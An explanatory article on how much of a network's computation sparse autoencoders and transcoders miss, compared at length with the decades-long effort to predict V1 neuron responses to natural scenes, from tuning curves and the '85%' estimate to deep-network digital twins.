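# How much of a network's computation feature-level interpretability misses

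## Features, dictionaries and four ways to count what is missing

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns inputs into outputs, in enough detail that a person could follow the steps. Much of this work is about features, which are properties the network represents, such as "this text is in French", whether or not any method has found them. Researchers train a second, simpler model to pick candidate features out of the network's internal states. They then describe each candidate in words and use the descriptions to explain the network's behaviour. How much these explanations leave out is an open question. One reason to ask it comes from neuroscience, where researchers had tidy descriptions of cells in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process images, but those descriptions predicted little of what the cells did during natural vision.

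### Why single neurons are hard to read

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), holds a list of numbers for each token, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The values that the numbers take on a given input are the activations. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token at a time. Neither part overwrites what it receives. As Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write it out, each part adds its output to the list already there:

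after attention = before attention + attention output

after the MLP = after attention + MLP output

This running sum is the residual stream. Because it is a sum, an analyst can split the state at any layer into the contributions of all the earlier parts.

The obvious unit of explanation is the neuron, a single coordinate of the MLP's hidden layer. Some neurons have a clear meaning, but many respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are usually called polysemantic.

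The leading explanation is superposition, the representation of more features than a layer has dimensions, along overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, start from a fact of geometry. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore give each feature its own direction w and store a whole set of features as a weighted sum:

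x = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Here x is the activation and each f is the strength of one feature. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that once features outnumber neurons, the pigeonhole principle rules out one neuron per feature, so some neurons must respond to several. This causes interference, because a reading along one feature's direction also picks up a little of every other feature whose direction overlaps with it. Sparsity limits the interference. If only a few features are active on any one input, they seldom interfere with each other, and a nonlinear step can remove the small false readings.

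A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of two features stored at right angles in two dimensions. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, although the directions do not overlap and no information is lost. Not everyone accepts that neurons are a bad unit, either. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons serve as well as learned directions for some purposes.

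### The dictionary and its error term

If features lie along unknown directions, one can try to learn the directions from a large sample of activations. The result is a dictionary, a set of directions whose sparse combinations approximate the activations. The standard tool for learning one is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with an encoder and a decoder. In a notation close to that of Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, it computes

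z = σ(E(x − b) + c)  (encoder)

x̂ = Dz + b  (decoder)

The activation x has d entries. The code z has m entries, with m much larger than d, and each entry is the activity of one latent. The columns of the matrix D are the latents' directions, and b and c are learned offsets. The function σ sets most entries of z to zero. In the simplest version it is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. We call these "latents" rather than "features" because we still need to check whether a given latent matches anything the network represents.

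Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + S(z)

The squared distance penalises bad reconstruction and S penalises latent activity. For S, Bricken and colleagues use the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latents' activities times a constant. Other designs keep only the k largest entries of z and need no penalty, or give each latent its own threshold and penalise the number of active latents. The average number of active latents is the dictionary's L0. Without a penalty or limit on activity, a wide dictionary could copy the activation perfectly using latents that mean nothing.

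What the reconstruction leaves over is the error term:

e = x − x̂, so that x = x̂ + e

Some researchers call it "dark matter". The second equation holds for any dictionary, good or bad, because e is defined to make it true.

A small case shows where an error can come from. Take three features in two dimensions, along directions 120 degrees apart, an arrangement that Shi and colleagues also use:

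w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose an SAE has learned exactly these directions, its encoder takes the dot product of x with each and applies a ReLU, and the offsets are zero. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 2, then x = (2, 0). The three dot products are 2, −1 and −1, the ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and the code (2, 0, 0) reconstructs x exactly. If feature 2 is also active, with strength 1, the activation becomes (1.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The code is then (1.5, 0, 0), the reconstruction is (1.5, 0), and the error term is (0, 0.87). The code misses feature 2 entirely and gives feature 1 a strength of 1.5 instead of 2.

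The error here comes from the encoder, which makes only one quick pass. The dictionary's directions are fine, since a search over all combinations of at most two features with positive strengths would find only the right answer, 2 and 1. The encoder's weakness is partly deliberate, because Bricken and colleagues worried that a stronger, iterative method might recover features from the activations that the network itself cannot read. A missing latent produces a different error. If we delete the third latent and activate feature 3 alone, the code is empty and the whole activation goes into e. We could not distinguish these two causes by the size of e alone.

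### What is stored and how one thing produces another

An SAE describes a representation, which is what a network has stored at one point. A computation is a rule that produces one representation from another. Suppose a layer holds the features "French" and "question", each either 0 or 1, and a neuron in the next MLP outputs ReLU(French + question − 1), which is 1 only for a question in French. SAEs trained on the activations before and after this MLP could list all three features and reconstruct those activations perfectly, but neither dictionary would contain the rule that connects the features.

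Computing with features can also require a wider network than storing them. Shi and colleagues restate a theorem by Adler and Shavit about features that are either on or off. If the number of features on at once has a fixed limit, the number of dimensions needed to store d features grows only as the logarithm of d. But a network of fixed depth and numerical precision that can be set to compute any ordered list of d pairwise "and"s needs a width that grows at least as fast as √(d log d). The theorem is about whole families of functions, and a single specialised function may need a much narrower network. Still, the theorem is a reason not to treat the number of stored features as a count of what a network can do with them.

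Transcoders are dictionaries aimed at computation. A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it takes the MLP's input and learns to produce the MLP's output. Its loss is

L = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output and the last term is again the L1 penalty. The error term is now the MLP's true output minus the transcoder's.

Dunefsky and colleagues explain the gain with surnames. Suppose an experiment on one sentence shows that an SAE latent for Polish surnames, before an MLP, drives some latent after it. Would English surnames drive it too? The experiment cannot settle that, because the path between the two latents runs through the MLP's own nonlinear neurons, and its strength changes with the input. Between two transcoder latents in different layers, the direct contribution of the earlier to the later is a product:

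(activity of the earlier latent) × (its decoder direction · the later latent's encoder direction)

Only the activity depends on the input. The dot product is fixed by the transcoder's weights, so it describes the network only to the extent that the transcoder copies it accurately.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses an extension of this idea called a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The paper uses these latents to draw a graph for a single prompt, showing which latents influenced other latents and, eventually, the output. Wherever the transcoder's reconstruction is off, the graph includes an error node, which adds the error term so that the sums are exact. Error nodes have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, so the graph shows how the errors affect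 the output but not what produced them.

### Four quantities with four denominators

Researchers have put a number on "what is missed" in at least four ways.

| Quantity | What counts as missing | Out of what |
|---|---|---|
| Activation variance | squared size of the error term | variance of the activations over a body of text |
| Lost behaviour | rise in prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation | rise in loss when the activation is knocked out altogether |
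| Circuit paths | strength of the paths that trace back to an error node | strength of all paths into the output, in one prompt's graph |
| Written descriptions | activity of latents that their descriptions fail to predict | activity of the tested latents on the tested texts |

The error term from the worked example, (0, 0.87), gives different but correct figures under the first three measures. Its squared length is 0.75 and the activation's is 3, so 25% is missing. (The usual variance measure makes this comparison over many inputs, around their mean.) Splicing means running the network with the reconstruction in place of the activation. If the next layer uses only the first coordinate, the loss of behaviour is 0%, but if it uses only the second, the whole signal is lost, which is 100%. If a later latent adds the two coordinates together, it receives 1.5 from the dictionary's latent and 0.87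 from the error node, so 37% of its input comes from error.

The behavioural figure also depends on the experimenter's choice of baseline. Suppose splicing in the reconstruction raises a network's loss from 3.0 to 3.2. If the baseline is setting the activation to zero, and that raises the loss to 13.0, the reconstruction's increase is 2% of the baseline's. If the baseline is setting the activation to its average, and that raises the loss only to 5.0, the figure for the same reconstruction is 10%.

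A latent's description can be inaccurate however small its dictionary's reconstruction error is, because the description's score does not include the error term. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) distinguish specificity, which is how often the concept is present when the latent fires, from sensitivity, which is how often the latent fires when the concept is present. If a latent labeled "mentions a dog" fires only on texts about dogs, but on six in ten of them, it has perfect specificity and 60% sensitivity. Ameisen and colleagues treat the coarseness of their written interpretations as a separate source of error.

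So the percentages can't be added or multiplied. If a dictionary explains 80% of the variance and its descriptions are 60% accurate, it doesn't follow that 48% of the network is explained. The 80% is weighted by variance, while the 60% may be a plain average over latents, which counts a latent that fires once in a million tokens as much as one that fires on every line. Shi and colleagues make the same point about published figures for "dark matter". They find the term used in three senses (activation variance, graph paths, and the share of prompts for which researchers judged their own explanation satisfying), which they call "not commensurable". Anthropic has used it in a fourth sense, for features so rare that no dictionary has extracted them.

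All four measures can miss another kind of failure. Shi and colleagues restate a construction by Chanin and colleagues in which one feature occurs only together with another, as "dog" does with "animal". Suppose "animal" lies along (1, 0) and "dog" along (0, 1). A text about a cat gives the activation (1, 0) and a text about a dog gives (1, 1). The natural dictionary has one latent for each feature and uses both on the dog text. An alternative dictionary has one latent along (1, 0) that fires on animals other than dogs and another along (1, 1) that fires on dogs. It also reconstructs both activations exactly but needs only one active latent on the dog text, so the sparsity penalty favours it.

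Because there is no error term, the variance missed is zero, splicing in the reconstruction doesn't change the network's output, and no path leads back to an error node. The description "an animal other than a dog" also predicts the odd latent's activity perfectly. But a later layer that reads along (1, 0) receives "animal" from both texts, and the dictionary has no latent for "animal".

Transcoders have a similar problem. Ameisen and colleagues note that a cross-layer transcoder with no error on its training data might still have learned a different function from the network's, and go wrong on unfamiliar inputs. According to *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, common sparsity penalties can encourage this by rewarding a transcoder that replaces a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gives the same output.

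## Why V1 tuning curves predicted so little of the response to natural scenes

Neuroscientists had similar trouble with cells in V1, where a model could match a cell's responses to one kind of image but fail on another. For decades they had studied these cells with bars, spots and gratings (patterns of parallel light and dark stripes) and summarised each cell with tuning curves. A tuning curve plots the cell's firing rate against one property of the image, such as the orientation of the stripes, while everything else stays fixed. Many of these curves have a single peak, so the cell is easy to describe in words, for example as "responds to near-vertical edges". Carandini, Demb and colleagues propose a harder test in *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (2005). They argue that we know what the visual system does once we can predict its responses to any image, including natural ones.

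### The standard model

A cell's receptive field is the region of the visual scene that affects its firing, along with a map of where light raises the firing rate and where darkness does. The standard model of a V1 cell starts from this map and has three steps.

The first step is a linear filter. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel, relative to the average gray, by a weight and adds up the results:

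L = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + …

The weights are positive where light raises the firing rate and negative where darkness raises it. In V1 they typically form long strips side by side, so L is largest for light and dark stripes that line up with them. A full filter also has weights for the last fraction of a second, so that the model can respond to motion.

The model then rectifies L, replacing negative values with zero, because a cell can't fire at a negative rate. A common variant called half-squaring also squares the positive values, which is written [L]₊².

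Finally, normalization divides the result by the combined activity of cells whose receptive fields cover the same part of the scene:

R = [L]₊² / (σ² + the sum of [L]₊² over those cells)

Here R is the predicted firing rate, up to a scale factor, and σ² is a constant. David Heeger's 1992 model includes this division, which explains how a pattern that has no visible effect on a cell by itself can weaken the cell's response to its preferred stripes. Suppose the preferred stripes give [L]₊² = 9, the sum in the denominator is also 9, and σ² is 1. Then R is 0.9. If a second pattern that excites only the other cells raises the sum to 18, R falls to 9/19, or about 0.47.

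These three steps describe simple cells, which David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel identified around 1960. By their definition, a map of a simple cell's light and dark regions is enough to predict its responses to spots of various shapes. Complex cells, the other large class, also prefer a particular orientation but respond wherever the light and dark stripes fall. The usual account of them, the energy model, adds the squared outputs of two filters whose strips are a quarter of a cycle apart. For a grating with the right orientation and stripe width, the two outputs are A cos θ and A sin θ, where A depends on the contrast and θ on the position of the stripes. The sum of their squares is

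A² cos² θ + A² sin² θ = A²

which is the same for every position. A simple cell with only the first filter would respond to half of the positions and be silent for the other half.

The model does well on laboratory images. In an experiment on complex cells in cats, described by Carandini and colleagues, Touryan, Felsen and Dan estimated each cell's filters from its responses to natural images, then used them to predict its orientation tuning curve for gratings. On average, the predicted peak was off by only 3.6 degrees and the predicted width by 6.3 degrees. But when they used filters of this kind to predict firing rates for complex images, the predictions for most cells were far less accurate than the noise in the recordings allowed. Both results can hold because a tuning curve measures the effect of varying only one of the many properties that vary together in a natural scene.

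### Separating noise from model failure

A poor prediction does not always mean a poor model. A V1 cell responds a little differently each time the same image appears, and no model that works from the image alone could predict those differences. To judge a model fairly, one has to divide the variance of the response into three parts:

- P, the part that the model predicts
- U, the part that depends on the image but that the model misses
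- N, the noise, which changes from one showing to the next

If the three are uncorrelated, then

share of total variance predicted = P / (P + U + N)

explainable share of the variance = (P + U) / (P + U + N)

predictive power = P / (P + U)

Predictive power is the share of the explainable variance that the model explains. Averaging the response over M showings of the same images reduces the noise from N to N/M without changing P or U.

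*Predicting neuronal responses during natural vision* (David and Gallant, 2005) reports a simulation in which one such cell has P = 0.25, U = 0.04 and N = 0.70. The table compares this cell with an invented one that has no noise but a much worse model.

| | Noisy cell, good model | Noiseless cell, poor model |
|---|---|---|
| P, U, N | 0.25, 0.04, 0.70 | 0.25, 0.74, 0 |
| Variance predicted, one showing | 25% | 25% |
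| Variance predicted, average of ten showings | 69% | 25% |
| Predictive power | 86% | 25% |

With a single showing, nobody could tell these two cells apart. Repetition separates them, and it also gives a way to estimate predictive power without measuring N directly. If ρ² is the share of variance predicted after M showings, the formulas above rearrange to

1/ρ² = 1/(predictive power) + (1/M)(N/P)

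So 1/ρ² falls along a straight line as 1/M shrinks, and the point where the line reaches 1/M = 0 gives the predictive power.

In real experiments, researchers must also estimate the filter from a limited recording, and a badly estimated filter predicts badly even if the model has the right form. David and Gallant correct for this in the same way, by fitting the filter to increasing amounts of data and extrapolating to an unlimited amount. For one of their cells, the model predicted 10% of the variance in the response to a single showing. Correcting for noise in the test responses raised the estimate to 18%, and also correcting for errors in the filter raised it to 25%. The last correction is the least certain, because the predictions were still improving when the filter was fitted to all the available data.

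### What happened with natural movies

David, Vinje and Gallant (2004) had already tested V1 cells with movies that imitated what a cell receives while an animal looks around a still, black-and-white photograph. Their model, which allows for both simple and complex cells, predicted about 20% of the total variance in the cells' responses. The study did not separate noise from the rest of the variance, so it could not show how much of the other 80% any model could have predicted.

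In the 2005 study, David and Gallant recorded from 72 V1 cells in two awake macaques. The animals kept their eyes on a fixed point while similar movies played over each cell's receptive field and the area around it. Responses were counted in 14-millisecond bins. David and Gallant fitted their models to about 90% of each cell's data and tested them on the rest, so that a model would not score well just by memorising noise.

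They compared two models. The linear model is a filter followed by a threshold, as in the first two steps above. The Fourier power model computes the amount of contrast in each frame at each orientation and stripe width, discards the positions of the stripes, and then applies a filter and a threshold to those amounts. Discarding the positions makes the model suitable for complex cells. It is also more flexible than the energy model because any orientation or stripe width can either excite or inhibit the cell.

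| Model | Share of total variance predicted | Share of explainable variance predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Linear filter | 13% | 21% |
| Fourier power | 19% | 40% |

The averages combine cells that differed widely. For one complex cell, the linear model predicted 3% of the variance and the Fourier power model 37%. For one simple cell, the linear model predicted 29% and the Fourier power model 14%. The corrected figures include only the 49 cells with enough data for a reliable extrapolation.

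The 40% figure favors tuning curves in two ways. It includes the correction for limited data, so it estimates what the Fourier power model would achieve with a perfectly fitted filter. The researchers also fitted the filters to natural movies, so the result does not depend on whether findings from gratings carry over. But neither model includes normalization as a separate step, and the Fourier power model can only approximate it with negative weights. The remaining 60% is therefore what one simplified model failed to predict. Some of it may come from mechanisms that neuroscientists already knew about, and models built since 2005 have predicted more of the response.

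The 2004 study tested whether findings carry over between kinds of image. It used a rapid sequence of random gratings, an equally rapid sequence of natural images, and the natural movies, in which the image changes in a more lifelike rhythm. The researchers fitted a separate filter to each kind and found that a filter predicted new responses to its own kind better than responses to the others. The rhythm of the images strongly affected how the cells combined information over time, while the spatial content had a subtler effect. The orientations and stripe widths that excited a cell stayed much the same, but those that inhibited it changed in complicated ways.

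The filter fitted to a cell can depend on the images used to fit it, even if the cell always follows the same rule. Suppose a cell's response to stripes of contrast c is c/(c + 0.5), which levels off as the contrast rises. At a contrast of 0.1 the response is 0.17, so a linear model fitted there has a slope of about 1.7. That model predicts a response of 1.7 at full contrast, but the true response is 0.67. Refitting at full contrast gives a slope of 0.67, which is too shallow for faint stripes, so no single linear model fits the cell at both contrasts.

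Predictions were even worse in V4, a later visual area. Carandini and colleagues report unpublished work by Gallant in which a Fourier power model predicted about 10% of the explainable variance in V4 cells' responses to natural images. The model left out how responses develop over time, so this figure is only loosely comparable with the 40% in V1.

### Where the 85% comes from

The best-known number from this debate is that 85% of V1's function was unexplained. Bruno Olshausen and David Field published it in *How Close Are We to Understanding V1?* (2005). Olshausen multiplies two estimates in the slides of a later talk, *What the other 85% of V1 is doing*: the share of V1 cells that experiments have adequately sampled, about 40%, and the share of those cells' variance that models explain, 30 to 40%. The product is

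0.4 × 0.3 = 12% to 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%

so between 84% and 88% is left over.

The variance estimate of 40% is based on measurements, but it is a share of the variance that remains after correcting for noise. The model from the 2004 study predicted about 20% of the total variance. If we used that uncorrected figure, the product would be 8%.

The sampling estimate is closer to an informed guess. Olshausen, in *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, the slides of an earlier talk, builds it from three groups of cells that experimenters tend to miss:

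- 5 to 10% with electrical signals too small to pick up
- 5 to 10% that do not respond to the test images
- 50 to 60% with low firing rates

If the groups do not overlap, these figures imply that 20 to 40% of cells have been sampled. Olshausen allows for some overlap and calls 40% a generous estimate.

Low firing rates matter most here, because an experimenter who moves an electrode through the cortex listening for activity will tend to stop at cells that fire often. Researchers have estimated from the brain's energy budget that cells in primate cortex average around one spike per second or less, yet many studies report cells with much higher rates even when nothing is on the screen. Olshausen assumes that firing rates follow an exponential distribution and that experimenters miss every cell below some threshold. The share of cells above a threshold t is then e^(−t/m), where m is the average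 rate. With a threshold of 1 spike per second, experimenters would miss 63% of cells if the average rate were 1, but only 22% if it were 4. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the true average rate and on how quiet a cell has to be before experimenters pass over it.

The multiplication also treats every unsampled cell as completely unexplained, which nobody had shown. If the standard model worked as well for the quiet cells as for the others, it would explain 30 to 40% of the variance across all of V1, leaving 60 to 70% unexplained. The 85% figure follows only if the model explains nothing about the quiet cells, or if "unexplained" includes untested cells. Including untested cells is reasonable when describing the state of knowledge, but then the figure doesn't measure how badly the model performs.

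The product gives every cell equal weight and measures only the prediction of firing rates, so it doesn't measure how much of V1's contribution to sight is unknown. The unexplained responses could be central to what later areas do with V1's output or matter little to it.

### The other problems that Olshausen and Field raised

Biased sampling is one of five problems on Olshausen and Field's list. The others would remain even if experimenters could record from every cell.

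Biased stimuli are a problem because V1 is nonlinear. In a linear system, the response to two images added together is the sum of the responses to each, so the responses to a well-chosen set of simple images, such as gratings or spots, determine the response to any other image. This isn't guaranteed in a nonlinear system, and experimenters can't test every image. Olshausen calculates that a patch of 8 by 8 pixels with 64 shades of gray has 2³⁸⁴ possible versions, which is more than 10¹⁰⁰. Experimenters therefore have to assume something about which images matter. Olshausen and Field choose natural scenes because they consider these the images most likely to bring out the nonlinearities that vision relies on.

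Olshausen and Field use "biased theories" to mean a habit of favoring tidy explanations. Researchers have more incentive to show where a theory fits the data than where it fails. The division into simple and complex cells may be an example, because it could partly result from how experimenters tested and measured the cells. David and Gallant's results offer some support for this. The Fourier power model was significantly better for 31 cells and the linear model for 11, but the cells did not fall into two clear groups. Olshausen and Field also question the idea that V1 cells detect edges. As of 2005, computer vision researchers had not managed to find even the outline of an object with filters of this sort, so "edge detector" may be a poor description of a cell's function even when the cell responds strongly to edges.

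Context makes a V1 cell's response hard to predict because most of the cell's input comes from the rest of the cortex. Olshausen cites one study in which less than 5% of the excitatory input to V1's main input layer came from the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), the relay between the eye and V1. In another, the LGN accounted for less than 35% of a cell's response. When James Knierim and David Van Essen added a textured background around a small bar, the responses of 122 V1 cells dropped by 34% on average. Experimenters can test such surroundings one at a time with bars and gratings, but the number of possible arrangements grows far too quickly to test them all.

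A V1 cell's response also depends on the activity of the cells around it. According to another study on Olshausen's slides, the ongoing activity of the surrounding population can account for 80% of the variance in a single cell's response. Much of this activity differs from one showing of an image to the next, so averaging over showings removes its effect along with the noise, though a model with access to the neighbouring cells might have predicted that effect. David and Gallant's 40% is a share of the variance that the image could explain, which may be a small part of the total variance in the cell's responses to single showings.

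The last problem, ecological deviance, is that the models predict responses to natural scenes poorly. Olshausen notes that they usually predict too weak a response, which a change of scale might fix, but that they also miss some bursts of firing completely and predict others that never happen. He takes this as a sign that the cells act as a network, and that predicting one cell's response will require recordings of the others.

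### Why the 2005 review disagreed with itself

Olshausen was one of eight co-authors of the review by Carandini and colleagues, and several of the others were more optimistic. Their best example is the LGN, for which Valerio Mante describes a model whose filter becomes weaker and faster when local brightness or contrast goes up. The researchers set almost all of the model's parameters with gratings, then tested it on two kinds of movie, one filmed by a camera on the head of a cat walking through a forest and the other taken from Disney's *Tarzan*. For the example cell, an ordinary linear filter got the timing of the responses right but not their size. The adjustable model came closer on both movies, even though it had no more free parameters at that stage than the linear filter. It still missed some sharp changes in firing, but there was a fairly clear way to fix this.

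This result also supports using simple stimuli, because the model was fitted almost entirely to gratings and still worked on a cartoon. The review compares this approach to the work of Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who found the equations for the nerve impulse by holding a cell's voltage fixed. They would probably not have found such simple equations if they had fed the cell realistic, constantly changing currents. Others reply that cells in the cortex may be specialised for analysing whole scenes. If so, researchers may need to start with natural images to find out what sort of model to build, then use gratings to work out the details.

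David Tolhurst describes a more encouraging V1 experiment, in which researchers flashed 500 photographs, for a tenth of a second each, while recording from simple cells in ferrets. For one cell, a purely linear filter's predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with the real responses, so they explained about 53% of the variance. Tolhurst notes that this was the best-predicted cell in the study. The photographs were also still, so the test left out the changes over time that made prediction so difficult in the macaque experiments. But the photograph that most excited this cell did contain a border that matched its receptive field. Tolhurst concludes that the nonlinear effects change how strongly simple cells respond more than what they respond to.

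The review's authors jointly conclude that the standard model accounts for about 35% of the explainable variance in complex cells' responses to natural scenes, and they agree that "crucial elements are missing". They disagree about whether those elements were already known. Neuroscientists had individually described many relevant mechanisms, including adaptation to recent images and suppression from outside the receptive field. As far as the authors knew, nobody had yet combined most of these mechanisms in a single model of V1 cells and tested it on natural movies. Without that test, the missing 60 to 65% of the variance could support either Olshausen's view that explaining V1 requires new theories or the more hopeful view that it requires a more complete version of the old one.

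## Better prediction of neurons since 2005, and how far the comparison holds

After 2005, some neuroscientists studying the V1 gap recorded from cells without first searching for responsive ones, and found that the standard model performed worse. Others replaced the standard model with deep neural networks, which predict more of the response but are much harder to describe in words.

### Recording without searching for responsive cells

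Köster and Olshausen (2013), in *Testing our conceptual understanding of V1 function*, recorded from all the layers of V1 in anesthetized cats, using a probe with 32 recording sites. The cats saw natural movies of up to half an hour and a 30-second clip repeated 60 times. Köster and Olshausen kept every cell that fired more than once a second on average, whether or not it seemed to respond to anything on the screen, which gave them 103 cells from five sessions.

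The repeated clip gave a rough ceiling on how well each cell's firing could be predicted. Köster and Olshausen averaged a cell's response over all but one showing, then used the average to predict when the cell would fire during the remaining one. They scored these predictions, and those of their models, by the chance that a moment with a spike gets a higher predicted value than a moment without one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

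The models were a linear filter, a Fourier power model and a flexible classifier that can learn almost any smooth rule. The classifier beat the linear filter on 94 of the 103 cells, but it scored only slightly above 0.5 for most cells. With an arbitrary cutoff of 0.6, 62% of cells counted as visually responsive in layer 4, where most input from the eye arrives, compared with 44% in layers 2 and 3, 29% in layer 5 and 8% in layer 6. Köster and Olshausen conclude that textbook cells exist but are in the minority.

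Some of this poor performance may be due to the experimental conditions. Under anesthesia, the cortex's responsiveness rose and fell over a few minutes, and about an hour separated the long movie from the repeated clip. For some cells, the models performed above their supposed ceiling. None of the models included normalization by cells responding to the surrounding scene. The study also left out cells that fire less than once a second, which were the main concern in Olshausen's argument about biased sampling.

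The Allen Institute (2019) reported a much larger survey, led by Saskia de Vries, Jérôme Lecoq and Michael Buice, of nearly 60,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice. The mice saw simple patterns, photographs and film clips. Fewer than 10% of the neurons responded as the textbook model predicts. About two-thirds of the others responded reliably to something, but in a more specialised way than the model predicts. The rest were active but did not respond reliably to anything in the experiment. Whether the mouse was running explained only a little of the variability.

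The 10% is a share of neurons and David and Gallant's 40% is a share of variance, so the two aren't comparable. A neuron that doesn't fit the textbook model may still be partly predictable. The survey also covered several visual areas besides V1, and mice have less sharp central vision than the cats and monkeys on which the textbook model is based.

### Deep networks against filters

*Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images* (Cadena, Denfield and colleagues, 2019) compared old and new models on the same neurons. Two awake macaques looked at 1,450 photographs and at synthetic textures derived from them, each for 60 milliseconds. The researchers counted each neuron's spikes in one 60-millisecond window per image. Of 262 neurons, they kept the 166 for which the image accounted for at least 15% of the variance in the response.

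| Model | Share of explainable variance predicted |
|---|---|
| Linear filter and fixed nonlinearity | 16.3% |
| One-layer network fitted to the recordings | 34.5% |
| Gabor filter bank | 45.6% |
| Three-layer network fitted to the recordings | 49.8% |
| Fifth layer of VGG-19 | 51.6% |

A Gabor filter is a small patch of stripes that fades out at the edges. The filter bank contains many Gabor filters, along with the energy model's sums of squares, so it can represent simple cells, complex cells and mixtures of the two. Other researchers had trained VGG-19, a neural network, to name the main object in a photograph. Cadena and colleagues left it unchanged and fitted only a weighted sum of its units to each neuron.

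Most of the improvement in the table came before deep networks, so their opacity does not explain most of it. Going from one filter to the Gabor bank added 29 percentage points, and VGG-19 added another 6. Each filter in the bank is easy to describe, but the fitted model of a neuron is already hard to describe briefly because it has 5,545 adjustable numbers, compared with 1,601 for the linear filter. The VGG-19 model has more than 25,000 per neuron, although most of them end up close to zero, and the parts of deep networks also lack simple descriptions.

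To find out what the deep networks had captured, Cadena and colleagues measured each model cell's tuning by showing Gabor patches to their three-layer network. The networks' advantage over the Gabor bank did not depend on whether a cell was simple or complex, or on how sharply it was tuned to orientation. This suggests that the Gabor bank lacks something common to most V1 cells. Normalization is one candidate, but as of 2019 the researchers knew of no work that had learned the whole normalization step from responses to natural images. They concluded that the best available models "lack a concise intuitive description".

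Another of their results is relevant to the dispute about simple stimuli. Networks fitted only to responses to textures, some of them closer to noise than to photographs, predicted responses to photographs about as well as networks fitted to photographs did. In the 2004 experiments by David, Vinje and Gallant, filters fitted to one kind of image predicted responses to the others less well. A sufficiently flexible model may therefore depend less on being fitted to natural images, though even these textures are much more varied than gratings. More data would probably not have helped the VGG-19 model, which predicted responses just as well with a fifth of the images.

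### Digital twins

Larger recordings have since let researchers build "digital twins", networks that predict how each recorded neuron will respond to any image or video. They can run experiments on the twin that would take far too long in an animal. For *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice. They trained the core of a network on eight of the mice, froze it, and fitted only the remaining parts to each new mouse. The network also receives the animal's eye position, pupil size and running speed.

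The network's score for each neuron is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, divided by the highest correlation that the noise would allow. With a new mouse's responses to less than half an hour of video, the median score was above 0.65. Networks trained from scratch on a single mouse needed more than an hour of video to reach that score. On a separate set of more than 70,000 neurons from one mouse, the median ranged from 0.58 to 0.76 across recordings.

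Correlations look higher than shares of variance. Squaring them gives a rough conversion:

0.58² = 34%, 0.65² = 42%, 0.76² = 58%

The conversion slightly overstates the fit, because a correlation ignores errors in the overall size of the response. Even so, about half of the explainable variance remains unexplained. The figures come from a different species and recording method than those of Cadena and colleagues, so the two sets of results don't show a trend.

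The twin also predicted responses to moving stripes, dots and noise, although it had been trained only on natural videos. For the 11% of neurons with the strongest orientation tuning, the preferred orientation found in the twin was typically within 4 degrees of the one measured in the animal. So a model of natural vision can yield accurate tuning curves, although researchers had not managed to build a good model from such curves.

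A network can predict neurons' responses without working the way a brain does. In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) recorded how the units in Wang and colleagues' network responded to 88 sequences of moving gratings and flowing patterns. In the early layers, they found groups of units that stayed active throughout every sequence. These groups have no counterpart in the retina. Activity in the stage that tracks changes over time looked more like that of real neurons. The next stage reached its accuracy by combining many specialised sets of units, but the units within each set varied less than biological cells of the same type do. Bertram and colleagues call the network only a "partial digital twin". Transcoders carry the same risk, since they can reproduce a layer's output using a different computation.

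### Turning the predictions back into words

Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, used digital twins to write short descriptions of 438 V1 neurons and 205 V4 neurons in macaques. For each neuron, they followed four steps:

1. The twin predicts the neuron's response to 1.2 million photographs.
2. A language model reads detailed captions of the 15 photographs with the highest predicted responses and writes a description of what they share. For neurons with enough background activity to suppress, it does the same for the 15 lowest.
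3. An image generator makes new images from the description.
4. The twin predicts the neuron's response to these images, after a search for the best position, size and rotation of each.

As a control, the researchers ran the same search on random photographs. The table gives the share of neurons whose best image reached each threshold. The thresholds are relative to each neuron's responses to ordinary photographs.

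| Threshold | V1, from description | V1, random | V4, from description | V4, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.1% | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| Above the 99th percentile | 80.6% | 0.7% | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| Below the 5th percentile | 56.6% | 23.5% | 97.6% | 13.3% |

The descriptions clearly contain information about what drives these neurons, but they were much less accurate about what suppresses V1 neurons. Lad and colleagues suggest that the images that suppress such a neuron may be too varied for one description to cover, or that current models are poor at expressing exact orientations and stripe widths.

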